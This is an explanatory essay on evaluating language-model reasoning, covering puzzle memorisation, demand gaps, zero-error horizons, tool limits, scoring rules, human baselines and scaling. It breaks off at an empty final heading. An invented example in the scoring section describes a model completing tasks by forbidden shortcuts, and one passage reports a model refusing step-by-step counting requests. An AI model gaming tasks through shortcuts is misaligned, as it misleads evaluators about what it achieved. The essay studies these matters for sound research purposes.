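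As a further check, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic. In one problem, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. On the rewritten versions, GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The smallest of these gains is only three or four problems, but all nine models tested did better on the rewritten versions.

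A model might also recognise the puzzle and take the edit for a typing error. The chameleon unpuzzle differs from its original by a couple of characters, and users mistype numbers, so answering the famous question can be a sensible way to help. People make a related mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If a model with a sound general method failed 40% of the time because it silently corrected the edit, a failure would favour memorisation by only 2 to 1.

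The football version doesn't settle this, since changing the setting removes both the memorised solution and any reason to suspect a typing error. Telling the model that the numbers are intentional would be a better check. Ullman's edits are less open to this objection, because an added sentence about transparent plastic wouldn't be mistaken for a typing error.

One printed answer counts against the typing-error explanation. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but by a long argument about remainders after division by three, like the one that solves the original. Its calculation used the new number of purple chameleons, so it had not treated the edit as a typing error. It still used the old method, although the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

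Malek and colleagues conclude that language models imitate their training data "rather than performing true reasoning". Their results are good evidence that memory of the originals caused many of the failures, but weaker evidence that the models couldn't reason, because the same models solved between 48% and 80% of the problems once the familiar wording was gone. Even then, the best model failed a fifth of the supposedly obvious problems, so either the models had some difficulty that memory doesn't explain or some problems were less obvious than intended.

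## Restricting how the model may answer

A test can become harder or easier while its questions stay the same. Maya's teacher could make his usual multiplication sheet harder by asking for the answers straight away, with no working on paper, or easier by printing four possible answers beside each problem. Researchers who test a language model make similar choices about how much it may write, which tools it may use, what form the answer must take and what counts as correct.

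### Picking an answer or writing one

Hu and Frank measured the effect of such choices by testing each ability with both a high-demand and a low-demand method. The difference in score is the demand gap. For two of their four abilities, the high-demand method was production, in which the model writes its own answer. The low-demand method was forced choice, in which the researchers supply the possible answers and check which one the model gives the highest probability. This works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to any answer the researchers give it.

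One of these abilities was analogical reasoning, which they tested with grids of digits like those in the dispute over analogies. The other was reflective reasoning, the ability to resist a quick but wrong answer. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The quick answer is that the coat costs $3, but then the chair alone would cost $13. The correct answer is $1.50. A model passed the forced-choice version if it rated $1.50 more probable than $3, while in the production version it had to write $1.50 itself.

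### Asking for a judgement about language

The other two abilities, word prediction and grammar, involve a contrast from Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, which compared two ways of finding out what a model has learned about language. For example, "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". The direct method gives the model the opening words and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. The other method quotes the opening words in a prompt, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after the question. To answer, the model has to interpret the question, apply what it has learned to the quoted words, and report the result. Hu and Levy call this a metalinguistic judgement.

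They tested three of Google's Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. The less a question resembled plain word prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct measurement. The models that did better than chance judged grammar more accurately when they saw both sentences at once than when they saw one at a time.

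Hu and Levy concluded that failing such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge. Other researchers had treated it as conclusive, including one group that asked GPT-3 to judge the grammar of rare constructions and inferred that it critically lacked understanding even of common words.

The linguist Roni Katzir argued that a language model has no gap between competence and performance. People can recover from a grammatical slip if they have more time, but a model computes its probabilities the same way every time, so in his view any failure shows a lack of competence. Hu and Levy reply that models do correct some errors when the prompt includes examples or they can write out their reasoning. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance.

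That proposal suits a linguist who wants to know whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement, but it suits a teacher less well if she wants a program that can tell pupils which sentence is wrong, because the metalinguistic judgement is the ability she needs. Hu and Levy's study is also limited because they put no worked examples in their prompts and left out chat models such as GPT-4, for which OpenAI did not provide token probabilities. OpenAI still restricts access to these probabilities. GPT-5.2 returns them only when its reasoning is switched off, according to *Using GPT-5.2*, the company's guide for programmers.

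### Larger demand gaps in smaller models

Hu and Frank tested whether such gaps depend on how capable the model is, using 13 openly available models from five families: Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. The models had between one billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. None had received further training to follow instructions.

| Target ability | Low-demand method | High-demand method | Gap smaller in larger models? |
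|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Find the most probable of the listed answers | Have the model write the answer | Yes (*p* = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Compare the correct answer with the quick one | Have the model write the answer | Not significantly |
| Word prediction | Read the probability of the right last word | Ask which word comes next | Yes (*p* = 0.005) |
| Grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which sentence is more grammatical | Yes, narrowly (*p* = 0.046) |

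The *p* values give the probability of a result at least this strong if size made no difference to the gap. The Pythia family was an exception in several comparisons, where its gap hardly changed with size. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because the Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text as the others.

Guessing makes the first two rows harder to interpret. A model with no ability that guessed at random on the chair-and-coat problem would score 50% in forced choice and close to zero in production, which is a large demand gap. Small models are the most likely to be guessing, and their guesses could produce the same pattern as a hidden ability. The grammar test avoids this problem because both methods offer two options, but its result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance. Word prediction provides the best evidence of the four. Its scores are probabilities,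 so lucky guesses can't raise them, and asking a question clearly adds a demand for a model trained to predict the next word.

### Why an ability can seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent when small models seem to lack it and larger ones show it. An auxiliary demand can make an ability look emergent even when the ability itself grows steadily. In the invented figures below, the score is again the success rate for the target ability multiplied by the success rate for one auxiliary demand.

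| Model size | Target ability | Meets the demand | Score on the high-demand test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 billion | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 10 billion | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 30 billion | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 98% | 88% |

A researcher who saw only the last column would conclude that the two smallest models lacked the ability and that it appeared at around 10 billion parameters. In fact, models of that size had become able to meet an extra demand of the test, such as understanding the question or keeping to the format.

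Hu and Frank found something similar when they tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training. Its direct score for word prediction rose quickly and then levelled off, while its score on the prompted version kept climbing. The model could predict words well long before it could do so in answer to a question. In the analogy test, forced-choice scores also improved earlier in training than production scores.

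These results don't show that any particular jump in the literature is an illusion. To find out, researchers would have to give the small models a low-demand test of the same ability. If the small models score no better than chance on that test too, the harder test's extra demands probably weren't holding them back.

### The parity of 11000

A stricter limit is to make the model answer without writing any intermediate steps. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, reports that under this limit OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the parity of the string 11000 wrong. The parity of a string of ones and zeros is 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if the number is odd. The string 11000 contains two ones, so its parity is 0, but GPT-5.2 answered 1.

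The task is trivial when worked out step by step. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which is to keep a single digit in memory and update it while reading the string from left to right. For 11000, the digit starts at 0, flips to 1 at the first 1, flips back to 0 at the second, and stays there. The method needs almost no memory but takes one step for every digit in the string, and a model that must answer immediately can't write those steps down.

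Sato measured what he calls the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. For parity, GPT-5.2's horizon was four. It got all 30 strings of one to four digits right and at least one of the 32 five-digit strings wrong. Someone tossing a coin would get the first 30 right about once in a billion attempts, so GPT-5.2 was not guessing and evidently had some way of finding the parity of short strings. The horizon doesn't measure how often it failed on five-digit strings.

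Because one mistake ends the horizon, a model can have a low horizon and a high ordinary score. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had a horizon of 42 for multiplication, although it got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right. The horizon of the 14-billion-parameter version varied between 26 and 43 depending on how the request was worded. Sato acknowledges this instability and defends it, arguing that an alarm should be sensitive. In his example, a system that runs a nuclear reactor misreads the status flag 11000 and opens a door. The smallest failure is worth knowing for that purpose, but "can't count to five" describes only the smallest failure his search found.

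The settings matter as much as the item. Sato ran the model without tools and had it take the most probable token each time. His prompt for multiplication told it to answer with only the integer. He does not state whether reasoning was on, but it was probably off, judging by OpenAI's guide. GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", the only setting at which programmers can adjust its temperature, which is the usual way to make it pick the most probable token. OpenAI also advises users who leave reasoning off to encourage the model to outline its steps before answering, which Sato's multiplication prompt forbade.

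*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) shows what GPT-5.2 can do at the same "none" setting when the prompt lets it write. The task was to say whether most of the digits in a list of 25 were 1s. In one printed answer, the model listed the position of every 1, counted twelve, and was right. In another, it said there were 13 without listing them, and was wrong. Permission to write helps only if the model uses it to count. When prompts told it to count one digit at a time, it sometimes refused, perhaps because OpenAI trains or instructs its models not to reveal their internal reasoning. These are single examples and not success rates, but a model that can list the twelve 1s among 25 digits can count past five.

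The evidence about GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on is mixed. Sato reports no parity result for that setting, but he does report that GPT-5.2-Thinking, the reasoning version in OpenAI's web interface, often accepted a nested string of eleven brackets as balanced. This is a mistake, since an odd number of brackets can never pair up, and lack of room to reason is a poor explanation for it. However, Sato gives no failure rate, and he found the mistake after trying many patterns. It is better evidence of a lasting weakness than the parity result, but it is unclear how common the weakness is.

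Written reasoning can make a large difference for other models too. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests models on following long chains of equivalences. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, got drastically worse as the problems grew, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning was wrong on about 22% of problems of size 144. At that size, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on and GPT-5-mini were each wrong about 1% of the time.

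Tests without intermediate reasoning are still useful. Many programmers leave GPT-5.2 on its default setting and need to know what it gets wrong there. People who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought also need to know how much it can work out without one. The June 2026 study *Think Fast* is explicitly about this restriction, so a low score in it is a finding about answering immediately. Sato's title omits the restriction, so a reader could easily take the result for a finding about counting.

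### Exams by hand and programs

Shojaee and colleagues barred tools from their puzzle tests and defend this by comparing the tests to an exam that students must do by hand. An examiner testing long division has good reason to collect pupils' phones, and the models had something like scrap paper, since they could write up to 64,000 tokens. But examiners normally set problems that a careful pupil can finish, and few pupils would make the 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake.

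Critics replied that deciding to write a program is part of the ability. A person who needed all the moves for ten disks would probably write a script, and most people would call that good judgement. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can already run code, so the critics asked why AI should be judged by the language model alone rather than by the whole system people use. Scores can depend heavily on what counts as the system. One OpenAI model received two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark under two harnesses.

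A test without tools is the right way to establish the Apple abstract's claim that reasoning models "have limitations in exact computation". The broader claim about generalisable reasoning needs more evidence, because a model can fail at exact computation and still choose a sound method.

Sorting a model's errors by type helps to show whether that has happened. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) does this for Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. A model makes a planning error when it chooses a combination that misses the target, and a calculation error when it chooses a good combination but gets the arithmetic wrong. Without tools, the model in the study made frequent calculation errors with both three and four numbers, while planning errors were much more common with four than with three. A calculator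 would remove most of the calculation errors but leave the planning errors.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that exact work beyond a certain number of steps should go to a tool in any case. In its four open models, the number of steps at which reasoning broke down grew roughly with the square root of the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). The fitted formula, 0.314 × √width, gives about 20 steps for a width of 4,096 and about 40 for a width of 16,384. If that held generally, making models larger would be a very slow way to extend the calculations they can complete. But the paper warns that the effect of width can't be separated from that of the number of layers or parameters in these models, and four models is a small sample. GPT-5 has done more than 2,000 additions in a single turn, so the limit must also depend heavily on the task and on how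 the model was trained.

Sato gives practical reasons for testing without tools even when tools are available. A model may not call a calculator for a small sum and get it wrong, or it may call the calculator and misuse the result. A system without tools is also simpler to maintain. These are good reasons to test both with and without tools, because the difference shows how much a user gains from the tool.

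| Condition | Example of a failure | What the failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no tools | GPT-5.2 on the parity of 11000, probably | The model can't do this reliably without written steps |
| Written steps, no tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the eight-disk tower | The model can't carry this out reliably in writing |
| Written steps and a tool for running code | GPT-4 on letter strings with a broken sequence | The model can't do this reliably even with that tool |

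Each claim in the last column is about one model on one task. The third condition is the closest to what a person with a computer could do, so a failure under that condition is the hardest to blame on the restrictions.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

After the model answers, the researcher still has to decide what counts as success. Shojaee and colleagues kept only the samples that followed the requested format. This favors the models, and it means badly formatted answers can't explain the collapse on large puzzles. If they had counted such answers as failures, a model that formatted its answers badly would have scored lower without planning any worse.

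They also used a rule called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts will pass about 93% of the time if it gets 25 tries. Under this rule, and with the same total number of tokens, standard models did about as well as reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The rule helps show whether a model can produce a right answer at all, but it is a poor guide to what a user will get from one attempt, unless the user can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

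A scoring rule can also change a headline figure by a factor of more than twenty. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. METR does not regard these figures as robust.

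An invented example shows how the rule for scoring shortcuts can have a large effect. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It completes 40 properly, gets the right result on another 40 by a forbidden shortcut, and fails the other 20. If shortcuts count as failures, the model scores 40%. If the researcher discards those attempts, it scores 40 out of 60, or 67%. If shortcuts count as successes, it scores 80%. A time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

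## Comparing the model with people

Maya's score of ten out of twenty on the dictated test means little without her classmates' scores, which her teacher never collected. He lacked a human baseline, which is a measurement of how well people do on the same items, reported with the test conditions.

Without a human baseline, answers that people would also give can look like mistakes peculiar to a machine. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) begins with a list of sentences whose grammar GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 mostly misjudged. One is "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which is grammatical because "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow. Another is "More people have been to Russia than I have", which is ungrammatical because "more people" needs a number for comparison and "I" doesn't supply one. The list compares the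 models' answers with a linguistic analysis but includes no human answers.

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, asked 120 people to rate seven of these sentences from 1 (ungrammatical) to 7 (grammatical). The sentence about the dogs averaged 2.1 and the one about the trip to Russia averaged 4.9. By the paper's count, people disagreed with the linguists on six of the seven sentences, or on five if the line between ungrammatical and grammatical is set at 4, the middle of the scale. People agreed with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on most of them.

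Dentella and colleagues anticipate this, saying that people misjudge such sentences because of distraction or limited working memory and can get them right on reflection. That is plausible for "The key to the drawers are on the table", where most people will see the mistake once someone points to it. But the models were judged on their first answers, so they didn't get the same chance to reconsider.

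If people fail a test under the same conditions as a model, a critic who takes the model's failure as proof that it can't reason must either conclude the same about people or drop the argument. The people's failure doesn't show that the model has the ability, because people and models may fail for different reasons. Human success is also limited evidence. Millière and Rathkopf point out that whether a demand is trivial depends on how the solver works inside, so a step that people take without noticing can still make a model fail.

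### Which people to compare with

Suppose the teacher now collects the scores he should have had at the start.

| Who takes the dictated test | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Maya | 10 |
| Average of her 30 classmates | 9 |
| The same classmates after a week's practice | 14 |
| The best of the 30, without practice | 14 |
| A market trader | 18 |

Maya is slightly better than her classmates' average and far worse than a trader. The classmates' average is the right comparison if the teacher wants to know whether she has unusual trouble. Their scores after practice are a better guide to how well she might do at the school fair after a week behind the till. The trader's score shows what an expert can do.

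The best classmate's score is the least useful, because luck inflates it. If all thirty had the same 45% chance on every problem, the best would still usually get 13 or 14. Counting a problem as solved whenever at least one of the thirty solved it would raise the human score further, to almost 100% on the same assumption.

Whether a model seems to match human ability can depend on which people it is compared with. *Puzzled by Puzzles* (2025) tests models on rebus puzzles, in which pictures or the placement of letters stand for a phrase. OpenAI's o3 solved about 55% and GPT-4o solved 27%. Non-experts solved between 22% and 45%, and the expert score was 81%. So o3 did better than the non-experts but fell well short of the expert score, while GPT-4o was within the non-expert range.

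People make mistakes even on very simple questions. According to *Language models and psychological sciences*, about one person in five believes that 400 is more even than 798.

### Nested sentences and forty practice trials

Even a study with human scores can mislead if the people had help that the model lacked. One long-running example concerns nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red." The inner subject and verb (the man holds) sit between the outer pair (the keys are), so a reader has to remember the plural "keys" while matching the singular "man" to "holds". Many linguists call such nesting recursion and regard the ability to handle it as a hallmark of human language.

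*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested 61 Italian psychology students and a small network trained on Italian Wikipedia. The students read 540 sentences at two words a second and judged whether each was correct. A third of the sentences contained a verb of the wrong number, like "the man hold". The students and the network both made more mistakes on the inner verb than on the outer one. When a phrase such as "near the cabinet" separated the inner subject from its verb, the students stayed above chance but the network fell below it.

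Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, then tested four sizes of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in English. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the right and wrong forms of the verb. The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red". When three more words separated the inner subject from its verb, the models preferred the wrong form more often than the right one, but only when the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. For example, after "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they tended to favour "hold". The evidence for "Unlike Humans" in the title comes from the Italian students, because the second study tested no new people.

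In the earlier study, Lakretz and colleagues argued that the comparison was fair because the network's training text contained 80 million words, more than a child hears in three years, and because both the network and people rarely encounter sentences of this kind. That argument covers what the network and the people had learned before the experiment, but not what happened during it.

| | Italian students | GPT-2 models |
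|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Told to look for errors | None |
| Practice | 40 sentences in each of two sessions | None |
| Feedback | After every sentence | None |
| Access to earlier words | Each word vanished after a quarter of a second | The whole text stayed available |
| Response | Judge a whole sentence | Researchers compared two forms of one verb |

Andrew Lampinen objected to the first three differences. According to Millière and Rathkopf, he put a few examples in the prompt to give the models roughly what instruction and practice had given the students. With these examples, language models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced. Millière also reports Lampinen's finding that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after training.

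The title compares trained people with untrained models. A defender of the original claim could say that the examples taught the models something they had lacked, and that may be true. But the students may also have learned something from forty practice sentences and hundreds of rounds of feedback, and their poor start suggests that they needed to.

The last two rows of the table favour the models, and examples in a prompt don't change them. The students' score is also hard to compare with a chance level of 50%, because it counts only the errors they missed. Someone who randomly called 60% of the sentences incorrect would catch 60% of the errors. To rule that out, a reader needs to know how often the students rejected correct sentences, which Lakretz and colleagues report separately.

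Guessing would be right half the time, so GPT-2's lower score means that something in the sentence, probably the plural nouns, consistently misled it. The result shows how these models performed without help, but not that people can process nested sentences in a way that language models cannot.

### Who was kissed?

A later dispute was about whether people tested on much shorter sentences may reread them. After their list of odd sentences, Dentella and colleagues gave seven models 40 questions about who did what to whom. One item reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy (expected answer "yes"). In another, Steve hugs Molly, Molly kisses Donna, and the question is whether Molly was kissed (expected answer "no").

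Each model answered every question six times, three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. The researchers ran most of these tests in December 2023. They also recruited 400 people online, who each answered half the questions three times. The people were right about 90% of the time. GPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, and the seven models taken together did no better than chance. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models "lack a real understanding of language", perhaps because they have no mechanism for combining words and grammar into meanings.

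An average over seven models describes GPT-4 poorly, since GPT-4 scored well above chance. Dentella and colleagues expected this objection and compared the best model with the best people. Fifty-one of the 400 people made no mistakes, and GPT-4 made some, so they concluded that even the best model is significantly worse than the best people.

That comparison has the same flaw as judging Maya against the best of thirty classmates. Suppose all 400 people were equally good, each with a 90% chance of getting any question right, and each gave the same answer whenever a question was repeated. The chance of a perfect record on 20 questions would be 0.9^20, or about 12%, so about 49 of the 400 would have one. The 51 perfect scores are therefore about what luck alone would produce among people of identical ability.

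Goldberg and colleagues asked 120 new people the same 40 questions, which they answered in one word. Half saw the statement and the question together, as in the original study. The other half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

| Who answered | Condition | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original study | Statement and question together | 90% |
| People in the rerun | Statement and question together | 85.2% |
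| People in the rerun | No rereading | 73.0% |
| GPT-4 | One-word answers | 81% |
| Falcon | One-word answers | 76% |
| o1-mini | Rerun with a newer model | 100% |

GPT-4 does better than people who can't reread the text but worse than people who can. Goldberg and colleagues prefer the version without rereading, because people normally understand language as it arrives and go back over a sentence only when they have failed to understand it. That is a reasonable account of everyday comprehension, but a language model has the whole text available when it answers, so taking the text away from people puts only them at a disadvantage. On this point the original study, which let people reread, had the fairer conditions.

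Neither result is decisive for GPT-4, because its score of 81% on 40 questions is uncertain by about twelve points in either direction. That margin is larger than GPT-4's lead over one group or its deficit against the other.

*A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the rerun, adds GPT-5 and compares both reasoning models with the people who could reread. This is a closer match, since those people had as much time as they liked and a reasoning model can write out its work. Both models answered every question correctly. However, the questions had been public for some time and may have been in the models' training data. Rakshit and colleagues wrote new sentences for their grammar test to avoid this problem, but kept the original 40 questions for the comprehension test.

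They also try to explain why their participants did worse than the original ones even with the text in view. They say the original 90% included two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, but Dentella and colleagues say they left those checks out. The disagreement hardly matters, because the checks made up only 5% of the trials, so removing them would lower 90% to about 89.5%. Repetition may explain more of the gap, since the original participants saw each question three times.

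The wording of the questions caused some of the errors. Forty per cent of the questions were about actions that people usually return, such as kissing, hugging and greeting. If Molly kissed Donna, readers would naturally suppose that Donna kissed her back, but they had to ignore this to be marked correct. People and the two weakest models, Bard and Gemini, made more mistakes on these questions. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that some people might read "kiss" as mutual.

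The marking was also open to dispute. Dentella and colleagues say they gave the models the benefit of the doubt, but the original marking counts a correct answer from Falcon as wrong. When asked whether Andrew was laughed at, Falcon replied that Molly had laughed at him. Goldberg and colleagues rechecked the longer answers and judged a quarter of the marks too harsh or mistaken.

For the published version, 350 new participants judged all 840 of these answers, and the researchers overturned a mark only where at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. That changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, a net gain of about 16 percentage points for the models as a group. The judges can be wrong too, since people in the same project got about 15% of the questions wrong with the text in front of them. The judges also did not reach 80% agreement either way on more than a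 third of the answers.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella, three members of the original team, had already answered similar criticism in a related dispute about grammar. Hu and other linguists had compared the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, instead of asking it for yes-or-no judgements of single sentences, and found near-perfect scores. In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), the three team members objected that fewer than half of the sentences came from the original study and that no people had taken the new version of the test. They also thought the marking was too generous. For example, Hu's team accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" from a model that had to reply with "C" for a correct sentence.

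Leivada and colleagues then looked for a single probability cut-off that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best one classified only about 60% of sentences correctly, similar to the original yes-or-no test. This objection is weaker than their others because long sentences and rare words also lower a sentence's probability, and comparing closely matched pairs is a way to cancel those effects.

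Their demand for equal standards is sound, and it applies to the rerun's ban on rereading, but it is a weaker objection to another of the rerun's results. Llama 2 gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one on all 40 comprehension questions, although its written answers had scored 66% under the original marking. People and the model both chose between "yes" and "no" here, so the two tests were fairly similar.

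### When the model succeeds by another route

Both disputes involved treating every failure as a missing ability, which Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight. They also describe mechanistic chauvinism, the tendency to conclude that a model's method lacks generality because it differs from the human one, even when the model does as well as the average person or better.

Their example is addition. A model that had learned a general procedure would be competent even if no person adds that way, but one that had stored a vast table of sums would not, because it could not answer a sum outside the table. Competence depends on how far the procedure extends to new cases.

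Human thought is arguably the natural yardstick for models, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to begin there, but they reject making the human method a necessary condition, since whether a model has an ability should be a question for evidence. Dentella and colleagues come close to imposing that condition when they write that intelligence "cannot in fact emerge as a side product of statistical inference". If statistical inference by its nature cannot produce intelligence, even a perfect score on their 40 questions would not be evidence of it.

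A model's method matters when it helps to predict where the model will fail. In their 2020 study, Lakretz and colleagues switched off parts of their Italian network to see which it needed. A handful of its 1,300 units carried information about whether a distant subject was singular or plural. In 19 more networks, switching off the two most important units reduced accuracy to chance, on average, when a singular noun separated a plural subject from its verb. They reasoned that such a small mechanism could not keep track of the inner subject while it was keeping track of the outer one, and correctly predicted that the network would fail on the inner verb. This is good evidence that the network's method was not general, and the evidence doesn't depend on how people read.

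The same distinction helps with the shuffled alphabets, where GPT-4 did much better once it could count letter positions with a program. Critics complain that this defeats the purpose of the test. Their complaint is fair if the target ability is making analogies without arithmetic. If it is finding the rule and applying it to new letters, the program matters only if it fails on cases where a person would succeed.

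### What evaluation reports disclose

Readers can check for mismatched conditions only if the researchers describe them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain that reports may place a model "above human average" without making clear how expert the people were, citing a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues. STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether an AI system could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies when writing it.

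If a test has a human baseline, STREAM asks the report to state:

- who the people were and how the researchers recruited them,
- how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's,
- how the researchers elicited their performance.

A report without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and give another point of comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a report could meet it fully and still describe a badly matched comparison.

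In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria for individual tests, at least one report fully met eight and partly met another eight. None fully described how the company had prompted and set up the model.

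The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Here the missing baseline hid a strength, and for biological weapons, understating a model's ability is more dangerous than overstating it.

Their own comparison is uneven on a set of virology questions, as they acknowledge, because the experts had to select every correct answer while Gemini had to pick only one. This could affect scores a lot. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on an early version of these questions when it had to pick one answer, and 44% later when it had to select every correct answer.

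### When people are the wrong standard

The right comparison depends on what the model is for. *Language models and psychological sciences* notes that developers of an assistant need it to be reliable and error-free, whereas psychologists who want a model of human thought should compare it with an average person and study its mistakes as closely as its successes. Ying and colleagues similarly distinguish a human-level system, which is as accurate as people, from a human-like one, which also hesitates and errs as they do. By the second standard, Bard's mistakes about kissing were more human-like than GPT-5's perfect score.

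A claim about whether a model meets a fixed requirement needs no human baseline. Suppose a hospital will accept a program for calculating doses only if it makes fewer than one error in 100,000. That limit comes from the harm a wrong dose does to a patient, so measuring how often nurses make mistakes would not change whether the program meets it.

Human failure on a test is relevant to a claim about ability because it suggests that a solver can have the ability and still fail. But a hospital patient who receives ten times the right dose is in the same danger whether the program that calculated it can't multiply or can multiply but misplaced a decimal point.

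Hospitals have also built their safeguards around human mistakes. A second nurse may catch a colleague's mistake, because the two are unlikely to make the same one on the same prescription. Two copies of one program may well make the same mistake, so a second copy is a much weaker check. A program that errs as often as a nurse could therefore let more wrong doses through.

The comparison with people matters again if there is no fixed limit and the hospital has to choose between the program and its present staff. The hospital then needs to know how well trained nurses do on real prescriptions, with their usual calculators and second checks. Comparing the program with untrained volunteers who work in their heads would overstate how well it does against those nurses.

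## Testing one model at one moment

A single careful experiment can show that one model fails one test. It can't show that models of that kind fail, because that claim also covers systems nobody has tested, including larger ones and ones not yet built. For example, a hospital that turns down a dosing program this year still has to decide whether next year's version is worth testing, and this year's error rate is little help. Supporting the broader claim takes a scaling trend, which is how a score changes with model size, training compute, inference compute or release date.

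### What two more scores add

Suppose a researcher gives a hard variant of a task to a model with 1 billion parameters, and it scores 2%. Based on that score, she might write that language models cannot do the task. She then tests two larger models from the same family. The one with 10 billion parameters scores 6%, and the one with 100 billion scores 20%.

All three scores are low, and a paper could report them as three failures. The trend is easier to see in the odds (successes divided by failures). They are 0.020 for the smallest model (2/98), 0.064 for the next and 0.25 for the largest, so each tenfold increase in size multiplied the odds by three to four. If that continued, the next model in the series would score between 43% and 50%, and the one after it between 69% and 80%. The trend might not continue, but a researcher who has only the first score cannot distinguish this family from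 one that scores 2% at every size.

She also needs enough problems. On a 100-problem test, two right answers are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2% to 7%, and six with a rate of about 2% to 13%. The rise from 2% to 6% could therefore be luck, but the rise from 2% to 20% is very unlikely to be.

A rising trend doesn't show whether the larger models have more of the target ability or are only better at meeting an auxiliary demand. Either way, it counts against the claim that models of this kind can't do the task.

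### Four ways in which models differ

Parameter count is only one measure of scale. Another is training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which also depends on how much text the model learns from. Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla had 70 billion, but the two took almost the same training compute because Chinchilla learned from roughly four times as much text. A chart of parameter counts therefore shows a large gap between them that a chart of training compute would not.

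Inference compute is the calculation a model does while answering. A researcher can vary it without changing the model, by switching reasoning on or off or by raising the cap on the chain of thought. A trend can be flat along one axis and steep along another. In the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, for example, making a model larger did not remove self-conditioning, but switching reasoning on did.

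Release date gives the least controlled comparison of the four, because size, data, training methods and often the harness change with it. Comparing old and new models shows whether current systems still fail, but not why the newer ones do better.

A study can test several models and still cover only one moment. Apple's puzzle study compared reasoning models with standard ones, but its main models all came out within a few months of one another. Performance can change a great deal in that time, as the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on disguised planning problems showed.

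### Declining scores that turned upward

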